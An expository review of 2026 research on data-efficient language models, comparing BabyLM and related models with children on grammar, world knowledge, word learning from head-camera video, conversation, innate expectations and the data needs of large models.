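The fourth round is part of a workshop scheduled for 28 October 2026 in Budapest, at the language-processing conference EMNLP (ACL, *The 2nd BabyLM Workshop*). The two English text tracks kept their word limits and the cap of ten passes. The organisers merged the earlier tracks for images and learning from a teacher model into these two. *BabyLM Turns 4* (2026) also announced a new track in English, Dutch and Chinese, under the theme of going beyond English. The scores below come from the public leaderboard and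 from entrants' papers. The leaderboard ranks all public submissions and does not determine the workshop's awards.

In the 10-million-word track, the highest overall score on 8 September was 42.25, for a model from Zhejiang University. The overall score is the average of nine quite different measures, so it isn't a percentage. The model led the best outside entry by only 0.45 points. An AI system called the Qiushi Engine developed it. In *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe how their system read the literature, designed and ran the experiments, and used the results to improve its next model.

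The individual tests are more informative. The table gives the range across ten of the leading entries.

| Test | What the model has to do | Guessing | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Pick the grammatical sentence | 50 | 67–73 |
| EWoK | Judge what is true in a described situation | 50 | 50–56 |
| COMPS | Match things with their properties | 50 | 52–55 |
| GlobalPIQA | Choose sensible everyday physical actions | 37.5 | 36–41 |
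| Entity Tracking | Say what is in a box after several moves | 20 | 17–29 |

The top-ranked model scored 49.8 percent on EWoK, slightly worse than random guessing. It ranked first partly because it did best on Entity Tracking and came close to human reading behaviour.

With 100 million words, the results were better but followed the same pattern. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score on 6 May was 80.75 percent, and that a model trained on French scored 85.97 percent on a similar test of Quebec French. The two tests contain different sentences, so the scores don't show that French grammar is easier to learn. The highest EWoK score among the 55 entries in the English track was 59.54 percent. It came from the model in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil, 2026), which handles the relations between words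 separately from the words themselves.

*Qwenfant* (2026) ranked first in the multilingual track when its developers submitted it. It beat its baseline by 11 points, using a larger network that processes single characters instead of tokens. Its developers also used a large language model to summarise the English training text and translate it into Dutch and Chinese. The resulting text fits the word limit, but its wording came from a model trained on far more language than any child encounters.

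A separate Chinese competition held its first round in 2026, and 18 teams reached its final stage. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) reports that BabyDeBERTa-zh won for language understanding, with a score of 60.99. RepDuet, which used measurements of brain activity, won the track for modelling human cognition. Other leading entries used the structure of Chinese writing, and one successful approach was to train a small model with a curriculum.

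### Grammar improves while world knowledge barely moves

The difference between grammar and world knowledge is easiest to see in models trained on increasing amounts of text. The 10-million-word figures below come from *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026), the 37-million-word figures from *Different Corpora, Different Skills* (2026), and the last row from Gülbahar and colleagues.

| Model | Words | BLiMP | EWoK |
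|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 million | 65.2 | 50.6 |
| GPT-BERT | 10 million | 71.7 | 49.5 |
| A larger GPT-2 | 37 million | 75.0 | 51.9 |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 79.3 | 52.3 |

From the top row to the bottom, the grammar score rises by 14 points and the world-knowledge score by less than two. On BLiMP, a few of the 2025 entries did about as well as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Learning grammar doesn't require a large network either. *Looped GPT-BERT* describes a 12-million-parameter model that scored 71.2 percent after training on 10 million words.

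Many patterns in English grammar appear constantly. Nearly every sentence contains a verb that has to agree with its subject, so even a small text collection gives the model millions of examples. Models learn grammar quickly at first and then more slowly. In a series of BERT-type models trained on Wikipedia and self-published books, the BLiMP score was 59 percent after a million words, 73 percent after 10 million and 80 percent after 100 million.

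Facts about the world are far more numerous than rules of grammar, and each one appears less often. People also seldom say what everyone knows, such as that a chair stays put when someone turns round. Gülbahar and colleagues found that bigger networks kept improving on COMPS, which tests knowledge of the properties of things, after their grammar scores had levelled off. They suggest that this knowledge depends more on memorising associations, which a larger network has more room to store.

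A model may score poorly on EWoK because it lacks knowledge or because it can't apply what it knows. To answer the item about Ben, it needs the relevant knowledge and must also use the sentence it has just read. Yang and colleagues give the example of a passage in which someone moves a key from a drawer to a box. A model that has learned to associate keys with drawers will predict most ordinary sentences well without keeping track of such moves. If the nearest few words are usually enough to predict the next one, training does little to teach the model to use earlier text.

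Design choices can change the scores. One 2025 study reported that splitting words into meaningful parts, such as "un" and "happy", raised scores by about 20 percent on EWoK and 40 percent on Entity Tracking compared with the usual method. But these tests are noisy at this scale, and no leading entry in 2026 scored nearly as well on EWoK as it did on grammar.

These results fit part of LeCun's argument. A two-year-old who has heard about 10 million words knows that chairs stay put and dropped cups fall. The models' results suggest that the words alone probably didn't teach this, so the child must have another source, whether the senses, evolution or both. The results do not support his claim that text can never teach such things. Llama 3.1 was trained on about 11 trillion words, more than 100,000 times as many as the larger BabyLM track allows, so a failure at 100 million words is weak evidence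 of what a model can learn from that much text.

### No learning from the prompt

The small models also lack in-context learning, the ability that makes chatbots so flexible. For example, a large language model that is shown three made-up words with their plurals, and then a fourth word, can usually give the fourth word's plural without further training. The human equivalent is Frank's example of a child who picks up a new board game from the rules.

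The BabyLM organisers wanted to drop fine-tuning from the competition because it takes a lot of computing time. They looked into giving models the GLUE tasks as prompts instead, but concluded that 100 million words are too few for robust in-context learning to develop. Entrants therefore still have to fine-tune their models for each task.

Charpentier and colleagues point to a likely cause, drawing on research led by Catherine Olsson. Olsson's team found that in-context learning relies on parts of the network called induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the same token will follow it again. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Okafor" once, an induction head helps the model continue with "Okafor" the next time it reaches "Mrs". Induction heads developed only after a model had processed 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

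Ten passes over 100 million words come to about 1.3 billion tokens, so BabyLM models stop training before they reach the threshold. That threshold comes from particular networks trained in a particular way, and a better method might lower it. BabyLM's organisers call this an exciting prospect for research. For now, the threshold is one of the clearest differences between these models and children, who can follow a new rule in a game long before they have heard 100 million words.

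### What this means for the claim that grammar must be innate

Linguists have argued since the 1960s about whether children hear enough speech to work out the grammar of their language. Noam Chomsky claimed that they don't, in what is called the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. The sentences a child hears are compatible with many different sets of rules, yet children reliably arrive at the right one. He concluded that they are born with knowledge that rules out the wrong ones.

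BabyLM models have no built-in rules of grammar, so their BLiMP scores count against a sweeping version of this claim. A learner with only general-purpose methods can pick up agreement, word order and much else from a child-sized amount of text. Some psycholinguists and philosophers go further and say that language models refute Chomsky. Bazin and colleagues reject this in their September 2026 retrospective, because Chomsky's argument was mainly about rare constructions, and the small models do badly on those.

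The standard example is how English turns a statement into a question. To make a question from "Mary who doesn't like her car does like her bike", English moves the auxiliary verb of the main clause to the front: "Does Mary who doesn't like her car like her bike?" A simpler rule would move the first auxiliary verb in the sentence and produce "Doesn't Mary who like her car does like her bike?" Both rules give the same result for short statements, so a learner who rarely hears long questions has little evidence to choose between them.

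Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained two kinds of network on 9.6 million words from CHILDES, then tested them on sentences where the correct rule and a simpler one give different results. A transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, followed the correct rule 26 percent of the time, and an older type followed it 15 percent of the time. Both had mostly learned the simpler rule.

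Other rare constructions give similar results. In "Which article did you file without reading?", "which article" is the object of both "file" and "reading". Giving "file" its own object, as in "Which article did you file the report without reading?", makes the sentence ungrammatical. The same transformer picked the grammatical version in only 31 percent of such pairs, although it reached 69 percent on a related construction. On PoSH-Bench, a newer test that focuses on constructions linguists argue about, a GPT-2 model scored 65 percent after 10 million words and 69 percent after 50 million. On forming questions, it scored barely above chance after either amount.

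Bazin and colleagues count a score near 90 percent as human-level and conclude that no model trained on 100 million words or fewer reaches it consistently. They consider adults a fair standard because by age five, after hearing about 50 million words, children process grammar much as adults do. That figure is near the top of Frank's range. An average child in Denver would have heard 23 million words by that age, which makes the comparison even less favorable to the models.

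None of this proves Chomsky right, as Bazin and colleagues say. However many models fail, researchers may just not have found the right method, and one success would be enough to show that a learner can manage without innate grammar. The failing networks also learned from transcripts alone, without the tone of voice and surroundings that accompany a question at home, so their failure may not be due to a lack of innate grammar.

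### Tests that reward shallow cues

A good BLiMP score does not always mean that a model has learned the rule being tested. "Mary likes" is a more common pair of words than "Mary like", so a model could choose correctly by counting how often words appear next to each other. Many sentence pairs in the test are harder, but the model always has two options to choose between, which makes the task easier. A person can tell that "Mary like her bike" is wrong without seeing the alternative.

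The first round included MSGS, a test designed to detect this problem. It trains a model on sentences whose labels fit two explanations, one about surface features, such as whether "the" comes before "a", and one about grammar, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing". New sentences then show which explanation the model has adopted. A score of 1 means the model always relies on grammar, and −1 means it always relies on surface features. ELC-BERT scored about zero after 10 million words and showed only a weak preference for grammar in the larger track. Most other entries relied on surface features. The organisers dropped the test in later rounds.

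The Qiushi Engine ran into the same problem in its own research. In one small experiment, its model seemed to have learned to remember which object belonged to which character. The team withdrew the finding after checks showed that the correct answer never depended on the character named in the question, so the model could score well while ignoring the question.

### Whether the models learn as children do

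A model can match a child's grammar score while learning in a very different way. The 2026 tests compare the order in which a model learns words with the ages at which children learn them. Nine of the ten leading entries in the 10-million-word track scored zero, meaning there was no reliable relationship. The tenth scored −15, so it tended to learn words in the opposite order to children. MoEP did well on this test in 2025, which suggests the mismatch isn't inevitable.

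The models come somewhat closer to matching how people read. People slow down at words they don't expect, and a model's probabilities help predict where. In the best 2026 entries, these probabilities accounted for about 8 percent of the variation in reading behaviour left unexplained by word length, word frequency and similar factors. The models do worse with conversation. A study by Raha Askari and colleagues in *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop* tested whether models detect when a speaker breaks an unwritten rule of conversation, for example by giving an irrelevant answer. Models trained on 100 million words scored well below children.

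Training is also less like a child's experience than the word limit suggests. A model that makes ten passes over 100 million words processes more words than an average Denver child would hear in 200 years. In 2024, the organisers defended repetition by arguing that people remember what they have heard and can keep learning from it. Bazin and colleagues reply that the organisers offered no evidence for this. Remembering the gist of a conversation is different from rereading its transcript word for word, although children also hear plenty of repetition.

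Written text raises a similar objection. About two fifths of the standard collection comes from books and encyclopedia articles. Most children can't read these until they are five or six, though adults may read stories to them earlier. Entrants who choose their own text often pick text that is even less like what a child experiences. AMLM-Hard-Decay, the 2025 winner on language tasks among models trained on 10 million words, was trained on no child-directed speech.

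GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words scored 61 percent on BLiMP whether the words came from CHILDES or from Wikipedia. The two groups also scored equally on Zorro, a similar test that uses only words common in speech to children. Bazin and colleagues take this as evidence that the models differ from children in some basic way, since a good model of a child should benefit from the kind of input children get.

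Their inference is weaker than it looks, because both sources may contain enough examples of ordinary grammar. The source did matter for the harder constructions in PoSH-Bench, where models trained on a corpus of mainly spoken language beat models trained on Wikipedia at every size tested, by 65 percent to 49 with 10 million words and by 69 to 57 with 50 million. The spoken corpus included child-directed speech, but its share fell from 40 to 18 percent as the corpus grew, so the advantage may come from conversation in general rather than from the way adults talk to children.

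## Why do children need so few words: sight, conversation or evolution?

Frank offers three explanations for why children need so few words: sensory experience, conversation and evolution. Each could be tested by giving a language model what it lacks and seeing whether it then needs less text. Researchers have tried adding pictures, conversation and built-in expectations. None has brought a model close to a child's efficiency, though some of the experiments are much fairer tests than others.

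### Learning words from one child's head camera

In 2024, Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and two colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera worn by one child, together with transcripts of 37,500 utterances from the same recordings. The video came from SAYCam, a collection of recordings from three children aged about 6 to 32 months.

Their network has two parts. One part turns a video frame into a list of numbers, and the other turns an utterance into a list of the same length by averaging the numbers for its words. During training, the program compares each frame with every utterance in a small batch. It converts the similarities, s, into a probability that it has found the utterance spoken at that moment:

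p = exp(s_match / τ) ÷ Σ exp(s / τ)

The constant τ controls how much small differences in similarity affect the probabilities. Vong and Lake (2025) set it to 0.07 in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*. Suppose a frame showing a ball has a similarity of 0.2 to "throw the ball", 0.1 to "where's your shoe?" and 0 to "time for lunch". The formula gives "throw the ball", the correct match, a probability of 77 percent, and training adjusts the numbers to bring this closer to 100. If people often say "ball" when a ball is in view, the numbers for the word gradually become more like those for pictures of balls. Psychologists call this cross-situational learning, and many think that young children learn some of their first nouns this way.

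The researchers tested the network by giving it a word and four frames, only one of which showed what the word named. It chose correctly 61.6 percent of the time across 22 categories, while guessing would score 25 percent. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on captioned pictures from the web, scored only 66.7 percent on the same test. Some categories, such as "floor" and "hand", are ambiguous in pictures from a camera on a toddler's head, so the highest achievable score is probably well below 100 percent.

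Vong and Lake then used speech-recognition software to transcribe the recordings of all three SAYCam children and trained separate models on each child's data. On a new test with 41 categories, the best models scored 51, 49 and 43 percent. The lowest-scoring model was trained on data from a child whose parents often talked to each other about things the camera didn't show. With about 3.5 times as much data from the first child, the score on the original test rose slightly, from 57 to 63 percent.

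These experiments show that a child's surroundings contain enough information for even a fairly simple learner, with no special rules for learning words, to link common nouns to objects. That was in doubt because earlier models of cross-situational learning mostly worked from tidy, handmade lists of the objects present.

### Good vision makes nouns cheap

Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on a much larger scale in *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*. They trained on 2,441 hours of video from 48 children, taken from BabyView, a growing collection of head-camera recordings. That is about seven months of one toddler's waking life.

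They also separated seeing what is in a picture from matching it to a word. Some of their models used an image network trained only on the children's video. Others used one trained on about 1.7 billion internet pictures, roughly thirty times the number of seconds a four-year-old has been awake.

On a four-picture test of 60 common objects, the best model with internet-trained vision scored 81.6 percent. The models with vision learned from the children's video scored above chance but far lower than that, whatever the amount of data. The test used stock photographs, which might have favoured the internet-trained network, so the researchers made a second test from frames of the children's video. The internet-trained network scored higher on that test too. Both kinds of network could sort the stock photographs into categories almost perfectly, so the weaker ones probably had difficulty with the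 clutter and blur in the children's video.

Most of the speech in the recordings was no help because it didn't refer to anything visible. An AI model classified only 10 percent of the utterances as referring to something visible, though a comparison with human judgments suggested the true figure was about 16 percent. When the researchers trained their best model on only the 10 percent the AI had identified, its score rose to 88.8 percent. That 10 percent comes to about 170,000 utterances, based on the recordings' average of 697 an hour.

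This is good evidence for part of Frank's explanation. A learner that already sees well can pick up the names of everyday objects from little speech. But the model relied on another AI system to pick out the useful utterances, while toddlers have to do this themselves. They get some help from noticing what a speaker is looking at, and those who respond more to such cues tend to learn words faster. A learner also has to ignore words that match nothing in view. *GAVAGAI* (2026) reports that, in a simulation with a realistic amount of irrelevant talk, a method forced to attach every word to some part of the picture scored zero.

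### Pictures have not reduced the need for text

A text-only model cannot match words to pictures, so success on this task doesn't show that sight reduces the number of words a learner needs. To test that, researchers have to check whether a model's command of language improves when it also receives pictures.

Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) ran such a check in *EgoBabyVLM*. They trained two kinds of model, one that matches pictures with text, much like Vong's, and one that writes captions. They used 863 hours of BabyView recordings and three other collections of similar size. The main test covers nouns, adjectives and eight grammatical constructions, using both common and rare words from each model's own training text. Guessing scores 50 percent.

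| Training material | Matching model | Captioning model |
|---|---|---|
| Children's head cameras (BabyView) | 53.6 | 50.5 |
| Adults' head cameras | 50.8 | 49.3 |
| Instructional videos | 56.1 | 51.5 |
| Captioned photographs | 66.5 | 61.9 |
| Captioned photographs, 75% of captions shuffled | 61.2 | 50.9 |
| Captioned photographs, all captions shuffled | 48.8 | 49.4 |

The models trained on children's video did little better than guessing. Frank and colleagues got better results from the same kind of recordings, but they had nearly three times as much video and tested only the names of common objects.

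Lin and colleagues attribute the low scores to how rarely speech matches what the camera shows. The rows with shuffled captions support this, since scores fell as more captions were attached to the wrong pictures. But mismatched speech may not fully explain the low scores. The matching model still scored 61.2 percent with three quarters of the captions shuffled, and three quarters is not far from the share of useless utterances in the children's recordings. Photographs that people have chosen and captioned are also clearer and more varied than a toddler's view of the kitchen.

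Training with pictures brought no real gain in language on its own, and this result matters more for Frank's explanation. Lin and colleagues tested the text part of each model before and after training it with pictures. For the models trained on BabyView, the average language score fell from 72.4 to 71.4 in the matching model and from 58.8 to 54.6 in the captioning model. Even with well-matched captions, the matching model only went from 76.2 to 76.4, and the captioning model dropped by seven points. Pictures also made essentially no difference on a test designed to detect visual knowledge, such as what colour or shape things are.

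BabyLM's image-text track had similarly disappointing results. Entrants could use 100 million words, and the organisers supplied a collection in which half the words were captions for 2.9 million images. In 2024, no entry beat the organisers' own baseline models. Charpentier and colleagues report that the only entry in 2025 scored 19.9 overall, against 29.9 and 31.1 for the two baselines. On the language tasks alone, the baselines scored 55.8 and 54.7, about the same as an ordinary GPT-2 trained on 100 million words without pictures, which scored 55.4.

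Ganescu and colleagues did better in a 2025 workshop paper. Their model, which adjusts how much it relies on the picture for each word, beat the baselines. They also pointed out that the competition's rules held models back. For copyright reasons, the organisers had supplied images as lists of numbers from a fixed image network, so entrants who used them couldn't train the visual and language parts together. The organisers have said they will consider image collections with more open licences.

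These failures may count only against still images, fixed image networks and small datasets, rather than against grounding itself. Fixed networks can't be the full explanation, because Lin and colleagues kept training the visual part of their matching model and it still did badly. Still images may well matter, since a single frame doesn't show a cup tipping over or a hand reaching for it. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) addresses this by adding video clips to a training set drawn from 478 hours of SAYCam, whereas its predecessor paired utterances only with single images. The datasets are also small, as even the largest contains only seven months' worth of what a child sees and nothing of what a child touches.

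The failures count against the simple idea that a model will need fewer words as soon as it gets pictures to go with them, but they don't show that grounding is unimportant to children. Blind children learn to talk with a delay of only some months, so sight is unlikely to be the main reason children need so few words. Pictures may still add something to meaning. Frank and colleagues measured which nouns their model treated as related and found a correlation of 0.31 with adults' judgments. A model trained only on the text of the same utterances did better, at 0.45, but the pictures accounted for some of the human judgments that the text did not.

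If the senses explain children's efficiency, a text-only model will probably always need more words than a child, however good its learning method. Of Frank's three explanations, this one fits LeCun's argument best.

### Speech to children is not especially good training text

If the way adults talk to small children makes a language easier to learn, a model trained on such speech should do better than one trained on the same amount of other text.

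Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024), in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, tested this with five collections of about 29 million words each. These included the English part of CHILDES and TinyDialogues, a set of conversations that GPT-4 wrote about children aged 2, 5, 10 and 15. The table shows how GPT-2 models scored on the grammar test Zorro and on a test that compares the models' judgments of word similarity with people's.

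| Training text | Grammar (%) | Word similarity (correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| CHILDES | 78.3 | 0.24 |
| TinyDialogues | 78.5 | 0.42 |
| Wikipedia | 78.2 | 0.32 |
| Film and television subtitles | 81.0 | 0.38 |
| BabyLM mixture | 82.9 | 0.42 |

Language models trained on speech to children learned grammar no better than models trained on an encyclopedia, and they learned word meanings clearly worse than models trained on any of the other datasets. Among BERT-type models, those trained on CHILDES, a collection of transcripts of such speech, came last on both tests. Feng and colleagues suggest that variety helps, and that real transcripts contain slips, half-finished sentences and transcription errors.

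They also tested whether hearing simple speech first helps. CHILDES records each child's age, so they could train models on conversations with the youngest children first, the oldest first, or in random order. The grammar scores were 75.6, 77.6 and 76.9 percent, and these differences are little more than chance variation. But scrambling the sentences within a conversation made the CHILDES models somewhat worse at both grammar and word meaning.

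Other studies disagree about how useful speech to children is as training data. In 2021, Philip Huebner and colleagues trained a small network on 5 million words of such speech and matched the Zorro score of a much larger model trained on 30 billion words. Later researchers compared speech to children with Wikipedia or children's books in several languages, and some found it better for training while others found it worse. Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) review this work in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* and conclude that speech to children helps only on particular tests or with particular training methods.

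One possible reason is that researchers often split the transcripts into single sentences, which removes the conversation. Padovani and colleagues instead trained a model on 10 million words of dialogue between children and caregivers, always in sequences of three turns. It scored 56 percent on the grammar test BLiMP, compared with 72 percent for a standard model, and 50 percent on EWoK, the same as guessing. But it was better than the standard model at telling a child's real reply from a random one of the same length, scoring 64 percent to 58.

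### Models gain little from a teacher

A child takes part in conversation, so what the parent says next depends on what the child has just said or done, whereas a transcript of someone else's conversation is only text to read. To imitate this exchange, BabyLM's organisers added an interaction track in 2025, in which a small student model could learn from a larger teacher model. The teacher could correct the student, score its answers or write new text for it, but could not share its internal numbers or its probabilities for the next word. The student could receive at most 100 million words from outside, including the teacher's, and write up to 100 million of its own.

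In the organisers' baseline, the student continued a text and a Llama model rewrote the continuation to make it more grammatical, coherent and relevant. The student then trained on the rewrite and learned to prefer it to the original continuation. The winning entry, BLM, had the student complete stories. A Llama model scored each one for coherence, readability and creativity, and the student trained to raise its scores.

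BLM scored 37.6 overall, just above the baseline's 37.3. GPT-BERT, trained on text alone without a teacher, scored 43.5. Charpentier and colleagues conclude that interaction is not yet as effective as ordinary pretraining, although they expect researchers to keep working on it.

Padovani and colleagues also tried feedback, with similarly mixed results. They showed their dialogue model pairs of replies, one real and one random, and trained it to prefer the real one. This raised its score for recognising real replies from 64 to 68 percent. Rewards based on a larger model's replies or ratings did not improve that score, and no method meaningfully improved the model's grammar.

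These are weak tests of how conversation helps a child. The teacher judges the quality of the student's writing, while a parent mostly responds to what the child wants or is looking at. When a toddler points at a dog and says "cat", the parent answers about an animal they can both see. A student model also has to write passably before it can learn much from a creativity score, so this feedback may come too late to help with the basics.

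Evidence from children suggests that being spoken to is useful but not always necessary. Foushee and Srinivasan (2024), in *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words*, tested Tseltal infants in a Maya community in Mexico, where adults seldom address babies. The infants knew common nouns, as well as greetings that they could only have learned by overhearing other people. However, *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?* cites studies of hearing children with deaf parents as evidence that hearing speech is not enough by itself. The two findings are compatible, because Tseltal babies overhear people who are present and doing things together, whereas children who hear speech mainly from a television do not.

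If conversation explains why children can learn language from so few words, text-only models have no fundamental problem, because people can converse in writing. Frank thinks training on people's ratings, a form of interaction, probably explains why products such as ChatGPT respond so well in conversation, and he takes this as evidence that interaction matters. But models get this training only after processing trillions of words, so it doesn't show that interaction could replace most of them.

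### Children speed up and models do not

Children need to hear a word fewer times to learn it as they get older, and the comparisons so far don't account for this. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and use it the next day. Frank (2026) measured this change in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, using records of 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, whose parents had repeatedly marked which words the children said.

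His model gives the log-odds that a child of age t says a particular word:

log-odds = ξ + κ log(t / a₀) + log H − δ

Here ξ is how efficiently the child learns, δ is the difficulty of the word, H is a fixed number of waking hours and a₀ is a reference age. The important number is κ. If it is 1, every hour of listening counts equally and the odds grow in proportion to age, but if it is greater than 1, later hours count for more.

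In five sets of records from English, Norwegian and Japanese children, κ was between 10.6 and 13.3. A child's age grows by a third between 18 and 24 months. If κ were 1, the odds of saying a given word would also grow by a third, but with κ at 10.6 they become 21 times as high.

Frank then trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words from CHILDES, roughly what a three-year-old has heard, and measured how their predictions of individual words improved. The models' values of κ were close to 1. The comparison isn't perfect, because parents report what children say, and children may understand a word long before they can pronounce it. Still, the difference between children and models is very large, and it may partly explain why children need so few words.

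Pictures don't seem to cause the acceleration in children's word learning. The models that Frank and colleagues trained on head-camera video began linking words to objects after very little data and then improved gradually. One-year-olds have been awake for more hours than the recordings contain, yet they recognise few of the same words. They then catch up rapidly in their second year. Simpler speech at the start is probably not the cause either, because parents don't usually adjust their speech closely to a child's level, and training models on easier material first hardly helps them.

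Frank suggests two other causes: children's memory, attention and speed of recognising words all improve as they grow, and they use the language they have to learn more of it. A child who knows "feed" and "the" can tell that "feed the ibex" is about an animal, and can pick the right one by ruling out the goats and zebras she can already name.

This change over time is also central to *Constructing language* (Rowland, Westermann and colleagues, 2026), which sets out four components for a theory of how children build a language from what they hear. Judging by the paper's keywords, these appear to be active learning, dynamic development, a multimodal environment and a language-ready brain. The framework combines all three of Frank's explanations and fits his finding that children become better learners. But it is meant as a guide for building theories and doesn't yet specify how much each component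 contributes.

### How much evolution could pass on

Frank's evolutionary explanation includes a brain that is ready for language. He describes two versions of this explanation. In the first, infants are born with core knowledge, a basic understanding of objects, agents and events. They would expect an object to move as one piece and to continue existing behind a screen, and a person's hand to reach for something on purpose. In the second, infants lack this knowledge at birth, but their brains are organised to acquire it quickly.

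The size of the human genome limits the first version. The genome has about 3 × 10⁹ pairs of chemical letters. There are four possible letters, so each pair can store two bits:

3 × 10⁹ × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits = 750 megabytes

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador compared this capacity with the brain's wiring in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019). A human brain has around 10¹¹ nerve cells, each with a thousand or more connections, for a total of at least 10¹⁴. Identifying the cell that a connection leads to takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. A full list of connections would therefore need about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the entire genome can hold.

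Zador concluded that the genome must contain rules for wiring a brain instead of a complete plan. A short rule such as "connect to your nearest neighbours" can wire millions of cells. He argued that evolution has selected rules that produce useful behaviour at birth or make it easy to learn. Many animals can walk or find food within hours of birth, which leaves little time for learning.

The calculation rules out the idea that evolution gave children anything like the contents of a large language model. At two bytes per parameter, 750 megabytes would store 375 million parameters, while the largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion. But evolution could have given children a good method of learning, which might take up very little space. A modest amount of core knowledge might also fit, since the BabyLM organisers' larger GPT-BERT models have only about 120 million parameters.

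### Giving a network expectations in advance

Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths tested whether built-in expectations could help a network learn language, in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2025). They started with a mathematical description of which kinds of pattern are likely in a language, such as repetition and nesting, and used it to generate thousands of tiny artificial languages. A simple example of such a pattern is some number of A's followed by the same number of B's, as in AB, AABB and AAABBB.

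The researchers trained the network on a few example strings from one artificial language at a time, then measured how well it handled new strings from the same language. They used the result to adjust the network's starting point so that it would learn the next language faster. After many rounds, the starting point reflected what languages are generally like rather than the details of any one language. This roughly imitates evolution, which also shapes where a learner starts.

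The prepared network could learn a new artificial language from a few examples, as a learner with explicitly programmed expectations could. McCoy and Griffiths then trained it on millions of words of English speech to children. It did better than an ordinary network at recursion, where one phrase sits inside another of the same kind, and at priming, the tendency to expect a sentence structure that has just occurred. The benefit was much smaller for English than for the artificial languages, and the network still fell far short of a child's abilities. The experiment shows that expectations can make learning faster, but not that children are born with these particular ones.

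Building expectations about objects into models has helped only slightly so far. Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026), in *Objects Before Words*, built a system that first outlines possible objects in the SAYCam video, follows each one for a few moments, and then matches them with speech. Its design reflects an idea similar to psychologists' long-standing suggestion that children assume a new word names a whole object. The system scored 2.6 percentage points higher than Vong's model on a version of the four-picture test.

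A network may also be able to discover objects by itself, given the right task. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a network on pairs of BabyView frames less than half a second apart. The model receives the whole first frame and a tenth of the second, and has to fill in the rest. To do this well, it must take the appearance of things from the first frame and use the few visible patches of the second to work out how they have moved.

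The researchers could then find objects without labels by shifting one small patch of a picture, such as part of a cup's handle, and checking what else the model predicted would move. The parts that moved together belonged to the same object. After training on 868 hours of video, the model outlined objects nearly as well as several systems trained on labelled pictures. It also almost always predicted correctly what would happen when a hand pushed, lifted or separated objects. A version trained on 132 hours of video from a single child did about as well on most tasks.

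V-JEPA 2 did much worse on the tests with hands when Aw and colleagues trained it on the same children's video. So how a model learns can matter a great deal even when the data stays the same. The result also weakens the case for innate knowledge of objects, because the model had none built in. But its designers chose a task that suits a world of solid, moving things, and evolution may have done something similar for infants. The test clips were too short to show whether the model treats hidden objects as still existing, and its training included no words.

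The consequences for text-only models depend on what evolution supplied. If evolution mainly supplied a better way of learning, engineers could in principle build one into a model trained only on text, as McCoy and Griffiths did on a small scale with strings of symbols. If it supplied knowledge of objects and people, a text-only model would have to get that knowledge from its designers or infer it from text.

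## Does needing more data limit what a model can reach in the end?

A learner that needs much more data than another can still reach the same level if it gets that data. So even if a language model needs 100,000 times as many words as a child, it doesn't follow that the child can learn anything the model can't. An argument that this inefficiency limits what the model can eventually learn needs another claim, such as that useful text will run out.

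### Patel's case about data

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in some 200 million tokens by adulthood. He says the leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and he calls the difference close to a million-fold. A million-fold difference would require 200 trillion training tokens, which is at the top of his range. With LeCun's estimate of 30 trillion, the ratio is 150,000.

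Patel doubts that models have become much more efficient learners in recent years. He thinks developers have mostly given them more and better data, much of it made to order. Data companies hire lawyers to write realistic securities filings, consultants to write market research, and specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files. By his account, each skill takes hundreds of experts or more to write examples and marking schemes. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. Training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely.

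He points out that models anyone can download trail the best closed ones by only about four months, and he takes this as evidence that data drives progress. Competitors can train on a closed model's answers but can't see its developers' training tricks. The evidence is indirect, because competitors may discover the same tricks themselves.

Patel does not conclude that models will hit a ceiling. Someone who had to read all the public code on GitHub to become a competent programmer would be close to retirement when they finished, and could still work on only one project at a time. Developers can train a model on that code once and use what it has learned in billions of sessions. If teaching a model a skill costs $10 million and people use the skill a billion times, the teaching costs one cent per use.

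By this reasoning, inefficiency makes a skill expensive to train, but the expense is worthwhile if the skill is in demand. Inefficiency becomes a problem in jobs that constantly involve situations unlike anything in the training data. Patel considers software engineering one of these jobs, and says he would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

### Are the two learners doing the same thing?

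A child learns a language or two and the ways of one community from 100 million words. A large model's training text covers dozens of languages along with law, medicine, chemistry and programming, so a fairer measure might be the amount of data per thing learned. If a model has learned as much as a thousand people with different languages and professions, the ratio of 150,000 between the model's data and the child's falls to 150 per person's worth of knowledge. The thousand is a guess, because nobody has a good unit for counting what a learner knows, and a thousand people share much of their knowledge.

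Dividing this way shrinks the gap but doesn't remove it. BabyLM models read mostly everyday English and don't have to learn law or chemistry, yet after 100 million words they still know less about ordinary objects than a small child does. Patel also points out that an educated person doesn't need a hundred different professors to learn one more programming language, while a pretrained model still needs large amounts of expert data to learn one more skill. Both learners in that comparison start with a broad education and learn the same thing.

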